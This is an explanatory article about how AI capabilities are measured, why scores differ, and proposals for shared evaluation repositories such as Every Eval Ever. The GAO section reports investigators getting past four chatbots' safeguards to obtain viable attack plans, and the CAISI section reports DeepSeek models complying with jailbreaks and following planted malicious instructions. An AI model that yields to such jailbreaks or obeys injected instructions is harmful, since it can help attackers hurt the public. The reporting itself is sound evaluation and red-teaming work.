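# Shared neutral repositories of AI evaluation data, and who designs the tests

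## How an AI capability is measured, and what developers and regulators dispute

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, for instance whether it can repair a fault in a large program or give usable help with dangerous chemistry. Most evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. AI companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, customers use them to compare models, and governments have started to treat them as evidence about national security. The scores often differ, even when two parties test the same model for nominally the same ability. One proposed remedy is a shared neutral repository, where several parties contribute and consult results, test items and test procedures. "Neutral" means that no party with a stake in a result can decide alone what goes into the repository or comes out of it. How much a repository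 would help depends on what the parties disagree about.

The measured party is the developer whose model is being tested. A test the developer runs itself is a first-party evaluation. Outside evaluators, many of them small nonprofits, carry out third-party evaluations. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations. Public authorities write rules, audit, or order tests, and some also run tests themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce, is both a public authority and a third-party evaluator.

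### From a question to a score

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) anyone can download. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model's capabilities lagged about eight months behind the frontier. That figure depends on a long series of decisions made by several parties.

The first step is to choose the capability, and whoever commissions the test usually does this. For the scores in a product launch, that is the developer. In this case the choice began in the White House, whose AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. CAISI then chose five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, also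 puts this step first in its guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The network advises evaluators to write down why they are testing, define the "measurement construct" (the concept they mean to measure) in operational terms, and list what they leave out.

Evaluators next choose the test items. Most look through benchmarks published by academics, nonprofits and AI companies before writing their own. CAISI used nine benchmarks. OpenAI, whose models were in the comparison, had written one of them, a set of science problems called FrontierScience. CAISI had built two itself, CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking puzzles from a platform that Arizona State University developed. PortBench requires the model to rewrite a working command-line tool in another programming language. It is a held-out set, meaning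 that CAISI keeps the items from developers. This guards against contamination, the presence of test items or answers in a model's training data, which inflates the score.

The test protocol is everything else that determines how a test runs: the prompts, tools, time and token limits, number of attempts and scoring rule. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.) The harness is the software that feeds items to the model, gives it tools and records its answers. The evaluator normally chooses both. CAISI used a simple agent from Inspect, a widely used evaluation package. It allowed one million tokens, by its own weighted count, on PortBench and on the hacking puzzles, and half that on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', and says the likely reasons are differences in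 the system prompt, the surrounding software and the token budget.

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator puts into getting a model's best performance, through better prompts, extra tools, more attempts or further training. If an evaluator does too little, the score understates what the model can do. But an evaluator who adjusts prompts while watching the results on the final items will fit the prompts to those items, which can inflate the score. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes evaluators make. It recommends splitting the items before starting, with two to five for free experimentation, roughly 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent untouched until the final run.

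The evaluator nominally decides how much elicitation to do, but the developer being evaluated often controls the time available. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release but got four. A standard that several evaluators have adopted puts the time an independent evaluation often needs at 20 business days or more. CAISI faced no such limit with DeepSeek's V4 Pro because it ran the downloaded weights on rented hardware, using DeepSeek's recommended settings. To check that the model was installed correctly, it reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions.

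Scoring turns each answer into a number. The benchmark's author usually writes the scoring rule, though the evaluator can depart from it, as CAISI did when it reported a plain average on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 instead of using the official formula. A program can check the answers to some items. For others, a second language model grades the answers against a written rubric, and the Network wants human graders to check a sample of those grades. The evaluator also chooses how to combine repeated attempts, and different choices can give the same model very different scores, all of them correct. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of item on one attempt in five, and that attempts are independent. The average over attempts is 20 percent. If the evaluator counts an item as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. If at least three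 of the five must succeed, it is about 6 percent.

To get from nine benchmarks to one figure, CAISI borrowed a technique from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and benchmark items as exam questions. Each model *i* has a capability level θᵢ, each item *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the item is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

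CAISI fits the levels to the whole grid of results and rescales them so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Under this formula, Opus 4.6 has about a 75 percent chance of solving an item that V4 Pro solves half the time, and GPT-5.5 has about a 93 percent chance.

The evaluator also chooses the weights in this calculation. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain. The results table for V4 Pro has nine benchmarks, including one for abstract reasoning and three for mathematics. If only those nine were used, the one set of abstract puzzles would count for as much as the three mathematics contests together. (CAISI fitted its trend over time on 16 benchmarks and 35 models, so the exact weights behind the eight-month figure may differ.)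 Equal weighting is defensible, but it matters here because V4 Pro does very well at contest mathematics and much less well at the puzzles.

The last step is to compare the results with a threshold. CAISI used release dates, finding that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. Developers use risk thresholds. If a model appears very capable at hacking or biology, its developer may restrict what it will do for the general public or delay its release. In the United States, developers largely set these thresholds themselves and also decide what happens when a model crosses one.

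Design authority is the power to choose a test's tasks, metrics and scoring rules. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs. CAISI had both when it tested V4 Pro, because the model's weights were public. SecureBio could design its biology tests as it liked, but OpenAI gave it four days to do the work.

### Four things to disagree about

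Each step above gives someone grounds to object to the result, and the objections are of different kinds. The categories below are a working way to sort them and don't come from any standard.

- *The record*: what somebody ran, on which version of the model, and what came out.
- *The method*: how they ran it, from the prompts to the scoring rule.
- *Validity*: whether the test shows the capability that people take it to show.
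- *The consequence*: what anyone should do about the result.

A shared repository could in principle settle disputes about the record. It would need the full logs of inputs and outputs, the model version, the provider that served it, the exact evaluation code and the settings, which is close to the list that the Network tells evaluators to keep. The disputants need item-level data, which shows each test item with the model's answer and its score, rather than only an average score.

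A shared repository would reduce disputes about method but not end them. If it holds both protocols, anyone can see where they differ, and someone with access to the model can rerun the test to measure how much each difference changes the score. The right protocol still depends on the purpose of the test. The Network advises holding prompts constant to compare how models respond to a given prompt, and adapting them to each model to find what each can do at its best. Two evaluators can both follow this advice and still publish different numbers.

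A shared repository can provide evidence about a test's validity, such as whether models that score high on it also tend to score high on another test. That evidence does not determine what a term like "cyber capability" should cover. It also does not determine what should follow from a score, so two people may accept every number in the repository and still want opposite laws.

### The GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

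The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) normally audits federal agencies for Congress. In spring 2026, at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, its investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to obtain plans for attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, which is dated October 16, 2026 and became public on November 18, contains the findings.

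GAO chose the four platforms using survey and web traffic data and randomly assigned two to a mass-casualty bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm, according to MeriTalk (2026). It ran the tests without the developers' knowledge. Every platform's safeguards responded by refusing requests, deleting information or suspending an account, but investigators bypassed them with common techniques and obtained usable information from each platform in under 12 hours. GAO then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged the plans largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) describes flaws in the plans, including inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and an attack date on which the intended event was not taking place.

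GAO tested safeguards, the refusals and filters that limit what users can get from a model, rather than the model's capability. A model can be capable of helping an attacker but refuse to, or it can answer every request and still be of no use to one. The Network's guide leaves out safeguard testing for a similar reason, treating it as a separate field with its own methods. The two overlap in GAO's case, because a plan that experts find viable is also some evidence of the model's ability.

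The developers' replies covered all four kinds of dispute. OpenAI mainly objected to the record, because investigators had assembled the plans from chatbot responses, outside sources and their own experience, and it wanted to know which details had come from ChatGPT. GAO pointed to its methodology section and answered that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. That is probably true, but it doesn't answer OpenAI's question, which would require a transcript that traced each element of the plans to its source. Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and improve its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. GAO's published report omits the prompts and bypass techniques for fear that others would use them. The documents that would settle this part of the dispute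 therefore exist, but GAO has a good reason not to publish them, and a repository could hold them only if it restricted who could read them.

GAO also could not determine whether a safeguard or an error caused two platforms to delete parts of the investigators' chat histories. The companies could presumably tell from their own logs.

Anthropic made the stronger argument about method, and GAO agreed with most of it. GAO conceded that its tests captured one point in time, that it had run too few trials for statistical significance, and that the results did not support comparisons among the platforms. These limits followed from the design, which tested each platform once and used two different scenarios. SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, replied that it applies different moderation to different customers, and that GAO's paid, US-based accounts have a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones.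 If so, GAO measured one setting of Grok's safeguards among several.

The replies only hint at a disagreement about scoring. OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the tests. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the company identified three responses that fell short of its policies. If those three were among the 325, the failure rate is below 1 percent. In GAO's tests, an investigator kept trying, and the platform failed if it eventually produced a usable plan. OpenAI's count describes a typical exchange, while GAO's describes what a determined attacker can get. An average over attempts and a best-of-five score differ in much the same way. GAO's count seems more relevant to a question about terrorism. Full logs would let anyone calculate both.

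Anthropic's most serious objection was that GAO had no comparison group of people working without a chatbot, so it could not measure "uplift", the amount a tool adds to what a user could have done anyway. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful and said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. Yet the summary on its website states that the platforms turned existing information into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months", a claim about speed that the tests had no baseline for. The objection does not affect the narrower finding that common techniques got past the safeguards on four leading products, because that finding needs no comparison group.

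The companies' remaining argument was that the test is out of date. An OpenAI spokesperson said that GAO had examined an older version of ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok* (2026). OpenAI also reran the requests on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer answers. OpenAI is answering a third-party test with its own result, which nobody outside the company has verified, so the dispute about the record could start again. Even if the result is accurate, rerunning old prompts only tests whether the new model resists the old attack, whereas GAO's investigators would have adapted to whatever refusals they met.

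GAO did not address the political question of what should follow from its findings. It made no recommendations because it usually directs them to federal agencies, and this time it had reviewed private products. Hassan concluded that Congress must pass AI safety legislation quickly. Someone else could accept every fact in the report and still think that the companies' later repairs are enough, or that a public library poses a similar danger, so better records would not resolve the disagreement.

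### CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on September 30, 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some built by CAISI with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on frontier American models to follow malicious instructions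 planted in material they encountered. One American model cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many narratives that CAISI classed as inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party claims as the American models did.

The test of V4 Pro in April 2026 is the better case for sorting objections, because DeepSeek had published figures of its own. By CAISI's reading, those figures put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then some two months old. CAISI's tests put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Its results for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 go a long way towards explaining how both could be true:

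| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74% | 72% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software faults) | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | 44% | 60% |
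| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% |

The two models score almost the same on science and mathematics. Nearly all of the gap comes from the last three rows, the benchmarks that CAISI singles out as missing from DeepSeek's report. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's figure where it tried to, so the accuracy of the reported scores is hardly in dispute. The disagreement is about validity, specifically which set of tests should count as a measure of general capability.

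A developer can pick benchmarks on which its model does well. CAISI could also be suspected of selective testing, but it says it committed to its suite beforehand and did not select benchmarks by their results. The reason V4 Pro falls behind on some benchmarks is not clear from the table. DeepSeek's training may have leaned towards well-known public tests, or the model may simply be better at contest questions than at long practical tasks. CAISI calls ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set and PortBench "held-out and uncontaminated", which would favour the first explanation, but it also notes that some outside parties may have seen the ARC tasks.

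A shared repository could help with part of this by holding a dated copy of the benchmark list, which would let outsiders check the advance commitment. If it also held the grid showing which model solved which item, they could recompute the lag with other weights. CAISI could release that grid without revealing any PortBench tasks, because the formula uses only the results.

CAISI itself publishes much of the material for objections to its method. Its table has notes on the low SWE-Bench scores and the unofficial ARC-AGI-2 average. In another note, CAISI explains that it estimated the 32 percent on hacking puzzles statistically from a subset of the items. In December, CAISI (2025) warned that its newer scores for Chinese censorship were not directly comparable with those in the DeepSeek report, because it had since added questions. With item-level data, anyone could rescore the newer models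 on the old questions alone. Rescoring would not settle whether CAISI's list of "inaccurate and misleading" narratives is fair, which is a question of validity.

It also matters who produced each result. CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, using both its own tests and results that Z.ai reported. This is fine as long as every figure is labeled with its source. If someone copies the figures into a ranking without the labels, readers can't tell first-party results from third-party ones.

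The 2025 announcement went furthest beyond the data. Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, called the study an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluators seem to have been more careful. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that they described their findings as preliminary and limited to the domains they tested. The jailbreak and hijacking figures are a reason for caution about the three models in the study, but they don't support a judgement on foreign AI in general, since all three models came from one company.

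In its 2025 announcement, NIST listed cost among the areas where DeepSeek lagged. Within eight months, by May 2026, CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model that met CAISI's criteria for a cost comparison. Both findings may well be right for the models and prices they covered, but a buyer could not have relied on the first as a lasting fact about Chinese AI.

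## The case for a shared store of results and protocols

Most people who call for a shared store of evaluation results build or run evaluations themselves, and they argue from problems they meet in that work. Evaluators publish scores without the details readers need to compare them, and other organisations then pay to run the same tests again. Nearly everyone in the field would gain from a common record, but no single organisation would gain enough to justify building and maintaining one alone.

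The EvalEval Coalition, a network of researchers at universities and at companies such as IBM and Hugging Face, has started to build a shared store. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format for evaluation results and a public database that anyone can add to. By May 4, 2026, the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, and contributors had converted results from 31 formats to fill it.

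### Why evaluators want a common record

The maintainers of inspect_evals ran into the missing details. Their repository holds more than 70 published benchmarks that volunteers have rewritten for Inspect, the software package that CAISI used on DeepSeek. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) explains that volunteers check a new version by running leading models on it and comparing the scores with the published ones. If the scores differ by more than 5 percent, someone has to find out why. Such gaps are fairly common because the published descriptions leave out settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

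These checks also cost money. Volunteers run the whole benchmark when they can, but they often settle for a random sample, with a ceiling of $100 or 10 to 20 percent of the items. A small sample adds noise and may miss rare items that matter. Abbas and colleagues therefore ask for a shared database of trusted evaluation logs, with a record of where each log came from, so that organisations can reuse one another's runs. (They also want a common protocol for access to private test sets.)

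Reusing results saves the money needed to run evaluations again. Batzner and colleagues estimate that redoing the roughly 230,000 evaluations in their database would cost about $368,000, or $1.60 each, at the prices of an expensive model. They assume 1,000 questions per benchmark, with 100 input tokens and 20 output tokens per question, and add 60 percent for a second model that grades the answers. With a very cheap model and no grader, the total drops to about $4,000.

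Both sums are small compared with what AI companies spend, so for simple question-and-answer tests the savings alone don't seem to justify a new institution. The argument is stronger for agentic tests, in which a model uses tools to work through a long task. One run of Claude Opus 4.1 on the benchmark CORE-Bench Hard is listed in the database at $412, enough for more than 250 evaluations at $1.60 each.

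Evaluators also have a weak incentive to document their runs carefully. Batzner and colleagues describe evaluation infrastructure as a public good. The evaluator does the work of documenting a run, while most of the benefit goes to whoever compares or reuses the result later. Some developers may even prefer to leave some details vague, since it is easier to look good against a rival when nobody can check whether both scores came from the same test.

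A store is worth much more if it keeps item-level data. Han Jiang and colleagues argued in a 2026 position paper that a science of AI evaluation requires such data, and their OpenEval project collects and shares it. The statistical methods that Abbas and colleagues use for comparing models show what is at stake. Suppose model A answers 280 of 400 questions correctly and model B answers 264, a gap of four percentage points. With only the two averages, the standard error of the gap is

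√(SE_A² + SE_B²) ≈ 3.3 points,

so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −2.5 to +10.5 points, and the models could be equally good. Now suppose the item-level records show that the models got the same result on 360 questions, that only A was right on 28, and that only B was right on 12. Anyone with those records can take the difference *d* between the two scores on each question and calculate

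SD(*d*) / √N ≈ 1.6 points.

The interval shrinks to roughly 1 to 7 points, so A is probably better. Both calculations use the same models and the same test. The full records would mostly settle a dispute over whether A really beats B, which the averages alone would leave open.

### LLaMA 65B and three ways to score MMLU

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, noticed that LLaMA 65B's MMLU score was much lower there than in its developers' paper. MMLU is a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, with four options per question. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to the software that ran the test.

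Three versions of that software were in use. The first, from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, compared only the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the most likely letter as its answer. Stanford's package, HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), compared every token the model might produce, so the model earned a point only if the right letter was the most likely of all. The leaderboard used a package from the nonprofit EleutherAI, which compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, letter and text together. The prompts also differed slightly. EleutherAI's version left out the line naming the subject and put the word "Choices" before the options.

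Hugging Face ran several models through all three, with these results for four of them:

| Model | HELM | Original MMLU code | EleutherAI's package |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7% | 63.6% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.3% | 58.4% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 57.1% | 55.8% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 25.6% | 26.2% | 33.3% |

EleutherAI's package lowered LLaMA 65B's score by 15 points, placing it behind Falcon 40B, and raised GPT-NeoX 20B's by about seven. In the other two columns, GPT-NeoX 20B scores barely above chance. No fixed correction would convert one column into another, and a reader who knew only that each number was an "MMLU score" could not have worked out why the scores differed.

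In Every Eval Ever, the scores of 63.7 and 48.8 are separate records, each with the name of the package that produced it. A reader would see at once that the packages differed, a fact Hugging Face needed a long investigation to establish. The reader would still have to decide which score to use, a question Hugging Face found tricky. Restricting the model to the four answer letters raises scores but also gives weaker models a hint. The community settled the matter by convention when volunteers rewrote EleutherAI's MMLU test to match the original code.

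The episode also shows a risk of centralising evaluation. The leaderboard ran every model through one shared package, so one scoring choice changed all its MMLU results. Abbas and colleagues say their own repository carries this risk, because errors in a popular implementation can spread across the field. They add that a standard set of tests may miss abilities that nobody thought to include.

Developers kept reporting MMLU scores in their own ways. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) cites Google's launch of Gemini Ultra as an example of non-standard prompting that makes scores hard to compare. In response, Stanford tested models with the same simple prompts and published every prompt and prediction.

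Sometimes a stored record is enough to reconcile conflicting results without rerunning the tests. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Evaluators calculate it by adding up the model's prediction errors, dividing by the length of the text and taking the exponential, but some measure length in tokens and others in words. Batzner and colleagues show that the same predictions give Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 5.47 on a standard text when divided by tokens and 8.79 when divided by words. A single field naming the divisor explains the difference.

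### How Every Eval Ever works

Each record describes one evaluation run in a structured file, with five blocks of metadata:

1. Source: who produced the result, and whether the contributor ran the test or copied the score from a paper or leaderboard.
2. Model: which model it was, and which service or software ran it.
3. Configuration: settings such as the temperature and the maximum length of an answer.
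4. Results: the scores, their possible range, whether higher or lower is better, and any estimate of uncertainty.
5. Item-level data, which is optional and goes in a companion file. For an agent, this includes the tools it used.

A field in the source block marks each result as first-party, third-party or the contributor's own, based on the evaluator's relationship to the model. A ranking that used this field could separate Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.2 from CAISI's.

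Few people would convert their logs to a new format by hand, so the project supplies programs that convert logs from HELM, Inspect and EleutherAI's package. Volunteers have written other converters for public leaderboards. An automatic validator then checks that each submission has the required fields in the right form, and warns about likely duplicates. A maintainer reviews the submission and adds it to the database.

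Only a few fields are compulsory. If a contributor doesn't know the temperature, the field stays empty and counts as missing, because a guessed default could mislead later readers. These loose requirements let in many old results that a stricter standard would exclude. However, a valid record may contain little beyond a score, and the validator checks only the record's format, not whether the test was run as described.

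Once the maintainers accept a record, nobody can change it, since a silent edit would undermine any analysis that had already used it. To correct a small mistake, a contributor adds a new record, and the old one stays with a pointer to its replacement. If a result turns out to depend on faulty data, the maintainers mark it as retracted and give a brief reason, but don't delete it.

The maintainers keep contradictory records side by side and do not rule on which of two sound methods gave the correct score. Batzner and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an agent's developers complain that a leaderboard tested the agent with an outdated harness. The maintainers would keep the leaderboard's result, mark it as disputed, link to the discussion and invite the developers to submit a new run. When the paper appeared, nobody had disputed a contribution, so the rules had not been tested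 in a real conflict between parties with money or reputation at stake.

### Fourteen HELM benchmarks, run again

Batzner and colleagues tested whether such records help when two runs disagree. They reran three small open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on fourteen HELM benchmarks, converted their own results and HELM's official ones to the common format, and compared them item by item. They paired items using a hash, a code computed from the text of the prompt and the correct answer, so two items matched only if their wording was identical. The pairing worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, and most of the scores agreed.

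All three failures involved Entity-Matching, a benchmark about pairs of product listings. Each side had 1,000 items with the same ID numbers, but none of the items matched. HELM picks the items from a table by a random draw that is supposed to repeat exactly. A newer version of a data-processing library had changed the order of the rows, so the same draw picked different items. Anyone comparing the two averages would have unknowingly compared two different tests.

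The largest disagreement among the items that did match came from Pythia on a benchmark of synthetic reasoning problems. HELM's official record contained only empty answers, all scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers and a low score above zero. Pythia had also produced answers in the official run, but each began with a line break, which the settings treated as the signal to stop, so the software cut everything after it. The official run used the model through the hosting company Together.ai, and the rerun used a local copy.

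On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92 percent of the scores agreed for each model. WikiFact's settings make the answers partly random, so two honest runs will differ. If a model has probability *p* of getting an item right on any run, two runs agree on that item with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

With *p* at 0.04 for every item, that is about 92 percent. Real items vary in difficulty, which raises agreement because very easy and very hard items tend to come out the same way twice. The stored outputs also showed that the official files held one answer per question, although the settings called for five, while the rerun's files held five. This made the comparison slightly uneven.

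These diagnoses are probably the best evidence for keeping item-level records, but the researchers needed more than the records to reach them. With the common format, they could see that Pythia's official answers were empty, but they had to go back to HELM's own files and source code to learn why. For some smaller differences, mostly in Pythia's answers, they could not isolate a cause. They were also working with small models and single questions. Two runs of an agent that spends hours using tools have many more chances to diverge.

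### What evaluators leave out

Every Eval Ever runs no tests itself, so it can hold only what evaluators report, which is very little. The inference platform, the service that ran the model, is missing or unknown in 98 percent of the rows. This is partly because about 71 percent of the rows came through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, and papers often omit such details. When Batzner and colleagues gave each of the 31 formats equal weight, an average of 27 percent of rows included the platform and 23 percent included the temperature. The missing platform matters most for open models, because many companies host them with different software, whereas readers can often guess that a closed model ran on its developer's own service.

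*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a companion project from the same coalition, measures these gaps by combining records from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of benchmarks and models. For each result, its website shows whether someone could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether the score is comparable with other reports. Researchers can open a list of the missing settings, and policymakers get a plain sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

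The project covers about 102,000 results. Reuel and colleagues counted each combination of model, benchmark and metric once, and found that 96.5 percent lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. On 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and third parties had reported, the third parties' records contained 16.6 percent of the basic settings, and the developers' records contained none.

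Only 1.8 percent of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. Of those, 7.2 percent had scores that differed by more than a 5 percent threshold. But among the 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same metric, 51.9 percent exceeded the threshold. The higher figure seems more relevant to the disputes that a shared store is meant to address, though it comes from few cases and the threshold does not account for chance differences.

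These numbers show that most published scores lack information that would help to resolve a disagreement, but they don't establish that missing information causes most disagreements, because 98.2 percent of the pairs have only one score. Disagreements can have other causes, as when DeepSeek and CAISI differed mainly over which benchmarks to count.

It is also unclear whether evaluators will start to supply what is missing. Jan Batzner is optimistic, saying in IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* that "once the community sets a new standard, reporting practices shift." Reuel and colleagues point out that earlier forms and checklists for documenting AI systems never caught on widely, so they extract as much as possible automatically, though this can't recover a setting that a developer never published.

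### Stores with a regulator or a testing body behind them

A regulator can ask companies for records that a volunteer project would get only if they chose to share them. The European Union's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox by August 2027, where a company tests its AI system under the supervision of a public authority before putting it on the market. An official exit report sets out the findings. The Act also tasks the EU's AI Office with collecting findings across sandboxes. Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* that the AI Office can do this only if the results share a structure, which today's assorted testing tools do not provide.

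They propose open-source software with a shared data model, which records the output of every tool and any manual checks in one machine-readable format. A log of the data, code versions, settings and results is meant to expose any later tampering. Access depends on a person's role, so the company cannot read the authority's internal deliberations, for example, and the authority may have no right to see the company's trade secrets. A hospital or bank can run the whole system on its own premises, so sensitive data never leave.

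Access rules like these might also let a shared store hold the jailbreak prompts that GAO withheld. But the software is at an early stage. Buscemi and colleagues have used parts of it in one live sandbox, where it contributed to an official exit report. They rate their audit log and data model as only partly meeting the requirements, because both also depend on whoever hosts the system. The tamper-evident log covers two components so far.

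*The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium* (Frazier, 2023) calls for an organisation that would generate the results itself. Frazier argues that AI companies have a monopoly on the information regulators need to judge risks, and that lawmakers who act without it may write rules that protect incumbents or discourage research. His model is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers founded in 1959. The institute crash-tests cars, publishes ratings that buyers understand, and changes the tests as manufacturers learn to pass them. When carmakers advertised their 1972 models as safer, the institute repeated the tests it had run on the previous models and found that the new ones cost more to repair.

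Such a consortium would avoid the worst weakness of Every Eval Ever, since it would know exactly how it had run each test. But it would cost far more and would have to compete with AI companies for staff, as Frazier acknowledges. He also acknowledges that the comparison with cars has limits, because a crash is immediate and visible, while some harms from AI could take years to develop. The insurers also had a financial reason to fund crash tests, because they paid for the crashes. Frazier suggests that AI insurers could likewise fund tests if a market for AI insurance develops. Otherwise, he suggests a trust funded by the largest AI companies, or public money outside the yearly budget process.

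### A procedure for checking submissions

If companies submit their own results, somebody has to check them. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this without repeating every test. Each submission includes the original scores, the model's settings, the random seeds, confidence intervals and checks for contamination. An independent evaluator reviews this evidence before the result enters the common pool. Another evaluator then reruns 2 percent of submissions using the same materials and flags any rerun that differs from the submission by more than the reported confidence interval. If the parties still disagree, a governing body decides from the recorded evidence and logs the outcome. The researchers say the framework as a whole still needs testing in practice.

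Reruns of 2 percent would catch little if the sample were purely random. Leave aside the review of the package, and assume that a rerun always exposes a false result. A single false submission then has a 2 percent chance of discovery. For *k* false submissions, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.98ᵏ,

which is about 18 percent for ten. A company would have to submit 35 false results before discovery became more likely than not.

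Raza and colleagues, however, propose a sample that includes every submitting organisation at least once per cycle, rather than a purely random one. If the evaluator picks this guaranteed rerun at random from the organisation's submissions, a company with a single submission is certain to be checked. A company with 20 submissions, ten of them false, has a 50 percent chance of being caught by the guaranteed rerun alone, compared with 18 percent under purely random sampling. For a company with 500 submissions, ten of them false, the guaranteed rerun has only a 2 percent chance of finding a false one, so the rule deters small contributors most and the largest very little.

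The rule also conflicts with the 2 percent figure when organisations submit few results each. In a pool of 1,000 submissions from 40 organisations, 2 percent is 20 reruns, but covering every organisation takes at least 40. Two percent is enough only if organisations submit an average of at least 50 results each.

Any remaining reruns go mainly to submissions close to one of the framework's safety limits. For example, a system falls into the lowest safety band if at least 20 percent of the agent's actions are unsafe. Concentrating on these submissions is a sensible use of a small budget if the worry is that companies slightly alter borderline results. But a company willing to invent a number could choose one far from the limit and attract less attention.

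The test for a discrepancy may also be too lenient. The framework calculates its confidence intervals by resampling the test items, so they reflect how much a score might change with different questions. A rerun uses the same questions, so its score should be much closer to the original. On a benchmark with 200 items and a score near 50 percent, the 95 percent interval is about seven points either way, so a company that had added five points to its score would probably pass. Comparing results item by item, as Batzner and colleagues did with HELM, would be a stricter check.

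The governing body is the biggest difference from Every Eval Ever, whose maintainers refuse to choose between two valid methods. Such a body could settle whether a company ran the test it described. A case like LLaMA 65B would be harder. Reruns would reproduce both scores, so the body would have to decide which way of asking the questions counts as MMLU.

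## The case for tests designed by the developers

One view is that AI companies should write most of the tests whose results go into a shared repository, because they know their models best. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, describes a similar arrangement in which a company's own teams assess what a model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate, and outsiders complement that work where appropriate.

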